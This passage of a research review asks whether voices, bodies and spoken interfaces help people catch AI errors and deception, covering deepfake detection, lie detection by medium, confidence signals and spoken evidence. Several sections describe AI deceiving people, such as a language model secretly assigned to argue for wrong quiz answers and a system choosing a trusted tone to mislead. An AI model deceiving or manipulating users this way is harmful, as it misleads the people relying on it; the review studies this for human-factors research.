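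Wang and colleagues call this overtrust, but the video never established which time was correct. People forget appointments, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. Participants were also judging a fictional user's memory rather than their own. Everyone watched a robot, so a phone reminder with the same message might have persuaded just as many people. The study's more useful finding is that an explanation changed where people looked for the error, though it didn't significantly change which time they chose.

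### Does a body make a voice assistant more trusted?

Experiments on today's talking assistants don't suggest that adding a body reliably increases trust. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ten people with psychological training role-played distressed students and talked to language models that had either an animated human body or only a voice. They trusted the voice-only versions slightly more (7.5 out of 10, compared with 7.05) and rated them as more effective at addressing their concerns (8.15, compared with 7.2).

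One participant in the study by Wen and colleagues said that hearing only a voice let them imagine someone they trusted. People might also have conformed so much to the text box in Lee and Nass's study partly because they could picture whoever they found persuasive. Other participants in the study by Wen and colleagues liked having a friendly face to talk to, while some found the expressions distracting or even distressing.

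*Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study in which six people solved a small crossword with help from a gesturing robot and from ChatGPT's voice mode. Both used the same language model, GPT-4o. On average, people trusted the two equally to give correct answers, and they rated the voice-only assistant as more helpful.

Neither study isolates the effect of a body. The animated human and the voice-only agent in the first study used different voice systems. The crossword robot had a more mechanical voice, required people to press a button before speaking, and kept its replies to about 30 words. The studies had ten and six participants, so the averages could also shift considerably if the researchers repeated them. Neither study included planted errors for people to catch.

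*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), a much larger experiment, kept the conversation constant. About 785 people watched a video of a travel assistant helping someone plan a holiday. The assistant was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, with one of four voices ranging from basic synthetic speech to a real human recording. Body and voice both affected how human-like the assistant seemed, but neither significantly affected how much people trusted it. The assistant did its job in every video, so the result applies to trust in a machine that has shown no faults.

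A body can even lower trust. In *Driving With Agents*, Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2022) put 116 drivers in a simulator with an assistant either on the dashboard or on a display. When the assistant had a full human-like body, drivers trusted it less on the dashboard than on the display, apparently because they felt less in control. Their driving was no better or worse. Drivers may not want something that feels like another person in the car.

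### Errors people can see

Robots can make physical mistakes, which chatbots can't. Anyone watching can see a robot drop a cup, but a robot that gives the wrong time for the last train looks and sounds just as it would if the time were right. The drone-mission robot's voice and gestures gave no sign of which verdicts were wrong. People who are good at spotting a robot's clumsy movements may therefore be no better than anyone else at spotting its false statements.

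In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each assembled six tangram puzzles with a robot arm, which placed four of the seven pieces. The robot visibly failed on the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It might freeze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or fail to close its gripper on a piece and then go through the motions of placing it.

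Some of these failures are easier to recognise than others. The empty gripper is obvious to anyone who looks. The triangle is recognisable as an error only to someone who knows where the parallelogram should go, as the participants did. A pause could be a fault, or the robot could still be processing. Physical mistakes and mistakes in words are both easiest to catch when people know the correct result and it is in plain view.

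Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust and perceived intelligence rather than whether people noticed each failure. Both ratings fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in different ways, perhaps because a familiar fault is easier to anticipate. People gave higher ratings to robots that acknowledged a problem than to robots that didn't, particularly after the misplaced piece and the empty gripper. The researchers also cite Stiber and colleagues, who found that people react faster to more severe robot failures. Reaction speed is closer to a measure of detection, but that finding also concerns failures people can see.

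Seeing a robot fail doesn't seem to make people more careful about what it says, which could have helped them catch errors that are harder to see. Half of the people in the evacuation study had seen the robot navigate badly, and they followed it anyway. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe research by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot made an obvious mistake and reacted with human-like facial and vocal expressions. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no mistake.

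A robot that reacts to its visible mistakes might therefore lead people to think it would also notice when its statements were false. Researchers could test this by having the puzzle robot also give advice, some of it wrong. They could then count how much of the wrong advice people accept after seeing the robot drop a piece, with and without an apology.

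## Does hearing or seeing an AI help people notice deception?

In the experiments described so far, voices and faces mostly made errors harder to catch or made no clear difference. Research on deepfakes, recordings that AI has fabricated or altered, seems to show the opposite effect. People recognise a fabricated political speech far more often when they hear and see it than when they only read it.

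### Real and fabricated speeches

The best-known evidence comes from Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*. They used 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden or Donald Trump, half of which were real. For the other half, a voice actor performed invented words, and software altered the politician's lips to match. Participants received each speech in a randomly chosen form, such as a transcript, a silent video or a sound recording, and judged whether it was fabricated.

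The researchers told 501 recruited participants that half the speeches were fake, and gave them the right answer after each judgement. Another 41,313 people found the same test online and took it. A later experiment with 1,006 people gave no feedback and used better fakes, with synthetic speech that imitated the two presidents.

| Form of the speech | 501 recruits | 41,313 website visitors | 1,006 recruits, synthetic voices |
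|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% | 62% (with subtitles) |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. But the advantage of hearing a speech shrank from 24 points in the first column to 7 in the last. Part of that drop could come from the missing feedback. In a cleaner comparison, 302 people watched the improved videos with both kinds of voice. They recognised 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor and 72% of those with synthetic speech. Participants were therefore mostly hearing flaws in the imitation, which become fewer as imitations improve.

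The advantage of sound also depends on people looking for fakes. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech, without warning them about fakes, and counted replies that voiced suspicion. Participants suspected 32% of the fake videos with sound, compared with 6% of the real ones. With sound alone they suspected 13% of the fakes and 9% of the real speeches, and with transcripts 7% and 5%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1 for video with sound and 0.2 for both audio and transcripts, so people who heard a synthetic voice without video were hardly better at picking out fakes than people who read the words.

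Seeing a speaker can even make people more willing to accept a voice as real without helping them judge whether it is. Groh and colleagues played 206 people real speeches, some in the politician's own voice and some in an actor's, and asked whose voice it was. Genuine footage of the politician speaking gave no information about whose voice it was, and accuracy was 80% with or without it. But participants attributed 55% of the recordings to an actor when they only listened, and 45% when they also saw the footage. The published accuracies imply a sensitivity of about 1.7 in both cases and a criterion that moved from −0.17 with audio alone to 0.17 with footage.

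### How well people recognise current fakes

Voice synthesis has improved considerably since those experiments. In Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they sorted recordings into real and fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Participants could replay each clip and learned the answer after every round. The researchers had run the same game in 2021 with 13 older systems.

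| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech recognised as fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech recognised as real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d′ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong think people have become more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The last two rows, calculated from their percentages, suggest that listeners became both more suspicious and less able to tell real speech from fake. If only their suspicion had changed, they should have caught about 80% of the fakes in 2026, but they caught 71%. The comparison is rough, because some of the real recordings came from newer collections and the game played the more convincing fakes more often. Listeners caught 61% of the fakes made with commercial voices, the kind a scammer can most easily rent, which puts d′ for those voices at about 0.65.

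Silent video gives similar figures. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans viewed everyday scenes, half filmed and half generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They classified 62.5% correctly, with an average d′ of 0.66, and overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers correctly identified 79% of clips animated from a still image by software, but only 43% of clips generated from a written prompt alone. Reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) correctly identified 60% of generated crisis footage and 72% of real footage.

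Sound still helps, though by less than the early experiments suggested. *As Good as a Coin Toss* describes surveys that imitated a social media feed, with 1,276 participants. Accuracy was 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Thirty of the clips appeared with sound in one survey and without it in the other, and people judged 55.9% of them correctly with sound and 50.7% without. The gain was five points, compared with 22 in Groh and colleagues' first experiment.

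Flaws in a fake voice help only people who can hear them. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person on 30 clips of someone talking. When only the voice was fake, hearing participants recognised 90.3% of the clips as fake, hard-of-hearing participants 90.0%, and cochlear implant users 79.4%. d/Deaf participants recognised 41.2%, no more often than they doubted genuine clips. When the picture was also altered, accuracy across manipulated clips was between 84% and 87%.

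### A fake voice is not a false statement

In all these experiments, people judged whether a recording was genuine, not whether the speaker's claims were true. If a politician lied in a real speech, the correct answer was still "real", and if an AI-generated newsreader gave an accurate weather forecast, the correct answer would be "fake".

People who use an AI voice assistant already know that its voice is synthetic. When a traveller asks about the last train, the voice is equally synthetic whether the assistant gives the right time, makes a mistake, or follows an instruction to mislead. A listener who flagged every synthetic voice as deceptive would flag 100% of the assistant's lies and 100% of its honest answers, so their sensitivity to deception would be zero.

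Recognising a synthetic voice does help when the deception is about who is speaking, as when a caller claims to be from the traveller's bank. But cloned voices are already difficult to recognise as synthetic. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners in one set of tests mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

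*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scam calls. Two American men and two synthetic voices performed the same four scripts, such as a warning about bank fraud, and 22 people judged which recordings were human. They were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers report a d′ near zero, but with equal numbers of human and synthetic clips, accuracy that low implies a negative value of around −0.6, meaning listeners tended to label human voices synthetic and synthetic voices human. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a person, and the synthetic voices had all of these. With only four voices, the result may reflect those particular speakers more than synthetic speech in general.

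Every recording in that experiment was a scam, whether a person or a program spoke it, so correctly identifying a voice as human would not have made a listener any safer.

### How people judge human lies by medium

In studies of lying between people, participants judge whether a statement is honest, which is also what matters with an assistant. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. On average, people judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they leaned towards believing what they heard. Average d′ was 0.24, well below the figure for recognising synthetic speech.

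*Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, a review, reports that in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, people judged deception least accurately when they saw the speaker without sound and most accurately when they had audio, with or without a picture. One explanation in the review is that people who only see a speaker rely on stereotypes about how liars behave, while those with sound can also use the speaker's words. If so, a transcript would give people most of what they gain from audio.

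Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Told You So!*, discussed earlier. They collected 28 accounts of a bad experience, half true and half invented, from 14 people. They gave each of 246 participants eight accounts, either as audio recordings, videos or transcripts.

| Medium | Lies judged to be lies | Truths judged to be lies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 39% | 39% | 50% |
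| Transcript | 39% | 41% | 49% |
| Video with sound | 37% | 42% | 47% |

Participants called true accounts lies at least as often as they did false ones, so no group could tell the two apart. The lack of a significant difference between modalities therefore can't show that the medium is irrelevant, because participants had no ability to detect lies that a better or worse medium could change. The lean towards believing is clearer, and was almost the same in all three groups, which judged about 60% of accounts to be true.

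Older studies disagree about which format best helps people detect deception. Bogaard and colleagues cite some in which people did worst with video and sound together, some in which people did better with audio alone than with video for real transgressions, and some in which people did equally well with transcripts and video.

### What a voice could give away

The hope that a lying AI might sound wrong rests on the idea that the strain of lying changes a person's voice. Even in humans, this effect is faint. *Deceptively simple* describes a meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of lying, in which vocal pitch and response length were related to deception, but so weakly that they were almost useless for detecting it. The content of a statement is a better guide. Bogaard and colleagues note that liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more.

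Synthetic speech may lack even the faint cues to deception found in human speech. In many talking assistants, a language model writes the answer and a separate program reads it aloud. If the answer is "The last train leaves at 23:40", the speech program receives only that sentence. It has no access to the timetable or to any instruction to mislead the traveller, so the sentence sounds the same whether or not it is true.

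Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. The odds that an answer is a lie, once someone has both the words and the voice, are

P(lie | words, voice) ÷ P(honest | words, voice) = [P(lie | words) ÷ P(honest | words)] × [P(voice | words, lie) ÷ P(voice | words, honest)]

The first bracket on the right is the odds a reader of the transcript would use. The second measures what the voice adds. If the speech program receives only the words, any delivery is as likely for a lie as for an honest answer with the same wording, so the second bracket equals 1. Even a perfect listener would then do no better than a perfect reader. Real listeners could do worse, since they can't go back over the words, or occasionally better, if the intonation draws their attention to an odd word.

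The argument depends on the speech program receiving only the words, but some systems let the operator set the delivery separately. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) explains that audio deepfake systems typically separate what is said from who is speaking, and represent timbre, rhythm, accent and style separately. Bhatti and colleagues used such controls to make the same scam script sound calm or urgent, and wrote the hesitations into the script. If a language model also sends instructions about tone, the voice can depend on the model's aims. But a system that is trying to deceive has reason to request a tone that people trust, so a listener who treats tone as evidence could be worse off than one who ignores it.

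Timing is another gap in the argument. A model that reasons longer before lying than before answering honestly might start speaking later. But a person typing to the same model would see the same delay, and slow connections also cause delays.

About 60% of participants in Bogaard and colleagues' study thought that liars correct themselves more than honest people do, but the research cited in the study finds the reverse. Anyone who judges honesty by that belief will find a voice assistant that never stumbles more believable, even though the software makes it equally fluent whether its answers are true or false.

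### When one model produces both the words and the tone

Some speech models generate the words and their delivery together instead of passing finished text to a second program. The argument from Bayes' rule does not apply to these models. Whatever led the model to a false answer could also affect the pitch or rhythm of its speech, so the second bracket need not equal 1.

That makes a leak possible, but not necessarily useful to listeners. Fear or effort may tighten a person's voice, but a speech model has no vocal muscles, so any link between its tone and its honesty would be a by-product of training. If it learned the link from recordings of people, it would be copying a signal that human listeners can barely use. It might equally have learned from actors, who play liars as more nervous than most liars are, or from salespeople, who sound most certain when they are exaggerating. Further training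 to make the voice pleasant and steady could remove or reverse the signal.

Researchers could test this directly by having such a model speak the same sentences after being told to answer honestly and after being told to mislead, then asking listeners to sort the recordings. The sentences would need to be identical, because otherwise listeners could be judging the words. Researchers could also run the recordings through software trained on the same task. If the software could sort them and people couldn't, the voice would contain information that listeners don't know how to use.

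Designers can also make a system's tone of voice informative, as they did with the submarine system whose voice rose when it gave wrong answers. An assistant instructed to deceive does not automatically give a comparable cue.

### Persuasive AI in text and in speech

There is strong evidence that AI can mislead people through text. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took it alone, while others chatted by text with a persuader, either a person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned bonuses.

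Some of the questions resembled the Moses illusion. One asked which civilisation lacked a written language and offered "Incan" or "Shiamesh", a people the researchers had made up. Quiz takers knew that their partner's advice "may or may not be helpful", so they had reason to be on guard. The model still persuaded them more often than humans did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. Its honest arguments raised quiz takers' accuracy and its deceptive ones lowered it.

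This experiment tests deception in a stricter sense than most experiments on wrong advice, because the model had the correct answers to the factual questions and argued against them.

Newer systems are also more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters across 18,978 conversations. The researchers attribute the advantage to how much information the AI supplied and how quickly it did so. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human message length and writing speed.

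That finding is relevant to speech, although the study used only text conversations. A voice can't deliver several paragraphs in a few seconds, so if much of AI's advantage comes from how much it says, a spoken assistant might be less persuasive than a typed one. But a listener also has less opportunity to examine each claim, so the net effect could go either way.

There is little direct evidence on spoken persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". In one group, 24 people spoke with it aloud, and a separate program voiced its replies. Their views moved towards the model's side more than those of people who had discussed an unrelated topic (p = .002). This shows that a spoken AI can change minds, but the study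 did not test the audio group against the text groups, and the published totals leave only about nine conversations for the unrelated-topic group. Participants could also read a transcript as they talked, so they didn't have to rely on hearing alone. The statements were matters of opinion, so there was no lie for participants to detect.

A much larger project, *The Sound of Persuasion*, had 4,300 people talk by phone with AI agents that argued about politics. The researchers varied whether the voice sounded male or female and kept the instructions the same. The voice's gender made no difference overall, but female-sounding voices persuaded less when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. So the perceived gender of a voice can change how people receive an argument, even though it has nothing to do with whether the argument is honest.

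Studies comparing spoken and written recommendations have given mixed results. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people talked to an agent that recommended a camera. A voice whose intonation fitted what the user already knew gave users a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because the agent seemed more human and its advice more personal. This is consistent with false answers being more credible when spoken, but the camera advice was not deceptive either.

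Research on false news is also inconsistent. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found three false stories more credible as video than as text or audio. They also cite work finding that a deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than the same words in writing.

None of these experiments tested whether people catch more lies when the same AI deceives them in text or in speech. Schoenegger and colleagues tested lies only in text, and Moore and colleagues used both text and speech but didn't include lies. The drone mission compared speech with a text box, but its wrong advice was generated at random rather than designed to mislead.

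Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz could be adapted to fill the gap. One group would read the persuader's messages and another would hear them in a synthetic voice, and after each question both would say whether they thought the persuader was misleading them. Because the persuader argues honestly on some questions, researchers could measure the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate. If the speech program received only the words, the voice should give listeners no new evidence of deception.

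## Can spoken and embodied interfaces be designed so that errors are easier to catch?

If a voice itself gives no evidence of whether an answer is true, designers have to supply some. They can have an assistant state how sure it is, read out evidence, name a source or give a warning, and can make a robot hesitate. They can also make the answer easier to examine by shortening it or putting it on a screen.

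Without such help, people may think highly of a voice assistant that is often wrong. In *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (2025), ninth-graders worked on programming tasks with a spoken tutor that made many mistakes in its feedback. The nine students who rated the tutor gave it an average of 5.65 out of 7 for competence and dependability.

An added signal helps people tell wrong answers from correct ones only if it accompanies the wrong ones more often. Its value depends on the ratio

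P(signal | wrong answer) ÷ P(signal | correct answer)

Nowrin and Vertanen's low-confidence signal for dictation had a ratio of about 3.4 in their pilot study. A disclaimer on every answer has a ratio of 1. It may make people more suspicious, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Stating how sure the system is

The closest study to the missing experiment on spoken AI errors is *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), which predates today's assistants. It used a system that searches Wikipedia for answers to questions. The researchers hired 75 online workers for each of seven groups and asked each worker to accept or reject 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting.

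People who heard only the answer made the right decision 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the voice first said something like "I am 60 percent confident", the figure rose to 68.1%. That corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.4 to 1.0. The researchers had calibrated the system's confidence so that, for example, answers given with 60% confidence would be right about 60% of the time. Its confidence varied from answer to answer, so listeners could use it to identify the doubtful ones.

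Stating a confidence percentage aloud adds only a few words to an answer. But it helps listeners catch errors only if the percentage tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. A high percentage on a wrong answer gives them false reassurance.

People rarely quote percentages in conversation. They hedge with words such as "might" and "possibly", or they slow down, pause and let their pitch rise. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of hedge in *From Delays to Densities*. Participants received 12 forecasts of the night's lowest temperature, as speech, text or a chart, and decided each time whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget and an icy road cost $3,000, so salting made sense when the chance of freezing was above one third.

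In the first experiment, with 109 people, listeners gave their forecasts trust ratings 9% to 17% higher than readers and 6% to 14% higher than people with charts. They also took more risks, switching to salting only when the forecast was 0.4 to 0.5°F colder than the best switching point, while the other groups came within about 0.15°F of it. The difference was clear between listeners and people with charts (p = .004) but borderline between listeners and readers (p = .055).

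The risk-taking did not recur in the second experiment, with 396 people. Listeners' decisions were closer to the best policy than readers', because readers had become too cautious. Listeners again trusted their forecasts more than people with charts did (p = .043). The higher trust is therefore the more robust finding, but it provides little evidence about missed errors because the forecasts contained no errors.

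The second experiment also tested hedging words and tone separately. Some listeners heard plain wording, and others heard "might" and "could potentially". In each group, the voice was either ordinary or altered, with a 0.2-second pause before each number, numbers spoken more slowly and a slightly lower pitch. A fifth version added a rising, questioning intonation to the hedged wording and altered voice. None of these changes measurably affected listeners' decisions, confidence or trust.

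Spoken hedges may still be useful despite this result. All the forecasts were about equally uncertain and already gave the likely range in numbers, so neither the words nor the tone could show a listener which forecast deserved more doubt. The submarine system in Carter and colleagues' experiment had a large effect with tone alone because its voice rose only on the parts that were wrong. Stokes and colleagues note that some of the vocal features that convey uncertainty also convey emphasis, so a pause before "23:40" could make the time sound important instead of doubtful.

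A system that hedges every answer affects behaviour, but probably by discouraging people from using it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, studied students learning science and technical subjects with an error-prone chatbot. Students adopted fewer of its wrong answers when it always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers warn that designers need to keep students engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

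### A robot that hesitates

A robot can signal uncertainty by moving slowly, which is useful in a noisy factory or on a robot arm with no screen. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared this with a graphical display. They had 36 people pack pill boxes alongside a robot arm and told them that a factory mishap might have damaged some of the pills. For each package, the robot indicated how confident it was that its own pill box was sound. The person then chose whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

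Half the participants saw the robot's confidence as an array of pill-box icons on a phone attached to the robot's arm. The other half watched the arm hover over a box for up to six seconds and then take five to ten seconds to carry it, depending on its confidence. People who watched the robot hesitate shipped 7.0 packages out of ten on average, compared with 4.7 for those who saw the icons (p < .005). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot.

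The two displays may have conveyed different amounts of detail. Before the main experiment, the researchers showed online raters video clips and asked whether the robot's confidence was low, high or 100%.

| Robot's actual confidence | Raters correct, icons | Raters correct, hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Low (16–23%) | 83% | 97% |
| High (91–98%) | 77% | 53% |
| 100% | 77% | 50% |

Each display had only ten raters, so these figures are rough. They suggest that hesitation clearly shows when a robot is unsure but makes it hard to tell whether the robot is fairly sure or certain. Participants who saw hesitation in the main experiment similarly described the robot as either confident or not. Many of those who saw icons set a threshold, such as shipping only when confidence was above 95%.

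Some people who saw icons also became uneasy when the robot was 100% confident about all ten boxes, and thought it had malfunctioned. Only 7 of the 18 people with icons shipped every box in that case, compared with 12 of the 18 who watched for hesitation. Hesitation looks better here because Schömbs and colleagues defined the correct decision by the robot's confidence, not by whether the pills were sound. If the robot had been certain and wrong, the people who sent its boxes for testing would have caught the mistake.

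The experiment therefore shows that how a robot expresses doubt changes what people do, but it doesn't show which way helps them catch more errors. Hesitation also slows the robot, which spent about 14 seconds hovering and carrying at 19% confidence, compared with 5 seconds when it was certain.

### Reading out the evidence

People can use a system's confidence to decide how much to doubt an answer, but evidence lets them judge the answer themselves. González and colleagues tested this by giving workers either the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer or the whole passage around it. Some workers heard the evidence and others read it. Another group heard a sentence that the researchers had written to combine the most relevant facts from the passage. All these groups also received the system's confidence.

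| What came with the answer | Right decisions, heard | Right decisions, read |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and a condensed sentence | 71.3% | not tested |

Listeners did as well as readers when the evidence was one sentence, but seven points worse (p < .01) when it was a whole passage. With the passage, they did no better than people who heard only the AI's confidence. The gap depended on how much people had to take in, which fits explanations based on memory and pace better than the idea that speech always prompts less careful thought.

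The single sentence made listeners better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Compared with people who heard only the confidence, they rejected more of the wrong answers (66% versus 60%) and fewer of the correct ones (15% versus 24%, calculated from the published accuracies). Their d′ was higher (about 1.5 versus 1.0), while their criterion was nearly the same.

The density of spoken information seems to matter as well as its length. The condensed sentence took about 15 seconds to play, the same as the original sentence, but it helped significantly less and people more often described it as too long. Packing more facts into the same time seems to have cancelled the benefit. The full passage took 30 to 40 seconds to play, and over 85% of people who read it thought it was the right length, compared with 30% of those who heard it.

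The evidence probably looked more useful in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers removed questions that the system had answered correctly but with irrelevant evidence. In everyday use, correct answers sometimes come with irrelevant quotations, so an irrelevant quotation is a weaker sign of an error than it was in the experiment.

Even so, listeners with the best kind of evidence accepted a third of the wrong answers. Evidence can sound relevant without supporting the answer. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar, which has nothing to do with adoption. In another case, it said that baseball's National League had 30 teams. The quoted sentence seemed to confirm this because it began with 30 teams in two leagues, but it ended with the correct number,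 15 in each league.

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) compared spoken, written and graphical explanations in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*. They had 375 people rate the credibility of claims from fact-checking websites. Most participants saw an AI's verdict and an explanation with details such as how many articles supported or opposed the claim. People rated the claims more accurately with text or audio explanations than with graphics alone, and adding text or audio to the graphics also helped.

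But the researchers had set the AI's explanations to match the fact-checkers' verdicts, so nobody received wrong advice and the safest strategy was to believe everything. The experiment shows that people can follow a spoken explanation, but not whether spoken explanations help them reject a bad one. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) also compares spoken and written explanations, but it uses a simulation on synthetic data with no human participants.

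### When nobody can click the source

On a screen, an answer can come with links that let people check it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a written response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its responses included an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

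If disagreeing with Theta counts as flagging an error, the averages give these results:

| What came with the answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Sources alone raised d′ by about half a point and left the criterion almost unchanged. Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong, as the AI explanations did in Irons and colleagues' study.

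A language model had written these explanations to justify whichever answer Theta gave, so a wrong answer came with an argument in its favour. The quotations that helped González and colleagues' listeners came from Wikipedia and weren't written to justify an answer, so they could reveal that the answer didn't fit.

Explanations sometimes contained evidence of the error. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. A reader can look at both numbers together, while a listener would have to remember the first while hearing the second. An explanation of 180 words, the maximum in this study, would take nearly a minute to hear at a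 normal 200 words per minute.

Spoken claims usually lack such links. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, note that false claims in podcasts and voice messages spread without the hyperlinks, citations and on-screen labels that can accompany text. An assistant can partly make up for this by naming its source, which lets listeners judge the source's reputation. Gaiser and Utz found that listeners rate a claim lower when they hear that it comes from a poor source. The assistant can also quote the source, as González and colleagues' system did.

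Naming a source without quoting it helps less than one might expect. Most people treat a link on a screen as little more than a name. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked a link, 24% if they were offered links but didn't click, and 20% if there were no links. They clicked in only a quarter of the cases where Theta was wrong and offered links, but by these figures, those cases account for more than half of the overall improvement. People who click may be more careful in general, so some of that gain might not come from the links themselves.

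Checking also took time, with people spending 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. A voice assistant could send the link to the user's phone, but a traveller hurrying to the platform is unlikely to open it. The assistant could instead read out the one sentence about the departure time, which would take seconds and require nothing more from the traveller.

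### Spoken warnings

Some platforms attach warnings to false claims, and a voice assistant could read these out. Gover and Sharevski (2021), in *Two Truths and a Lie*, tested this with 304 Americans who used both Twitter and Alexa. Each heard a recording of Alexa reading either a misleading tweet about COVID-19 vaccines or a true one based on official health advice. Alexa gave a warning before the tweet, after it, or not at all. Participants then rated the tweet's accuracy on a four-point scale.

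The warning after the tweet made no significant difference, perhaps because it only told people to get the facts about COVID-19 and didn't call the tweet misleading. The warning before the tweet explicitly mentioned misleading and potentially harmful information. It didn't lower ratings of the misleading tweet (p = .889), but it lowered ratings of the true one from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate" on average (p = .002, d = 0.62).

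Gover and Sharevski attached warnings to a true tweet to imitate a malicious Alexa app. As intended, this made people doubt the tweet, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the warnings helped them reject something false.

The study used only one tweet of each kind, so the result may reflect those particular claims. The misleading tweet described doctors linking a vaccine to a death, and no authority had officially refuted it at the time, so people may have seen it as an open question. Those who didn't want the vaccine were more likely than others to believe the misleading tweet despite the warning before it. The study also had no written version for comparison, so it can't show whether spoken warnings work worse than printed ones.

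### Shorter answers, transcripts and replay

Designers can also make the answer easier to inspect without changing the evidence. In the chatbot study by Li and colleagues, students caught more errors in logic when the chatbot's answers were shorter. This may be because finding a flaw in an argument requires holding its steps in mind together. Shorter answers did not lead students to consult other resources more often, so they seem to have helped with errors that were visible in the answer itself.

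Brevity should help listeners even more than readers, because listeners lose their place more easily, but the chatbot study did not test this. *Investor decision making* (2022) offers some support, finding that investors made worse use of information they heard than of information they saw, especially numbers. The researchers suggest adjusting the length of spoken information and favouring non-numerical content. A train timetable is mostly numbers, so an assistant might do best to say one departure time and show the rest.

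Shortening an answer also has a drawback if it removes the evidence. The condensed sentence in González and colleagues' experiment shows that designers can't avoid this trade-off by fitting everything into fewer words. They have to choose one useful piece of evidence and offer the rest on request.

A transcript lets listeners look back at a suspicious word, see wrong words that sound like the right ones, and click a source. The best evidence for adding text to speech comes from the cockpit. Pilots made fewer readback mistakes when they had text as well as speech, but they flew less accurately with both than with text alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether people catch more of a talking assistant's errors when they can also read its words.

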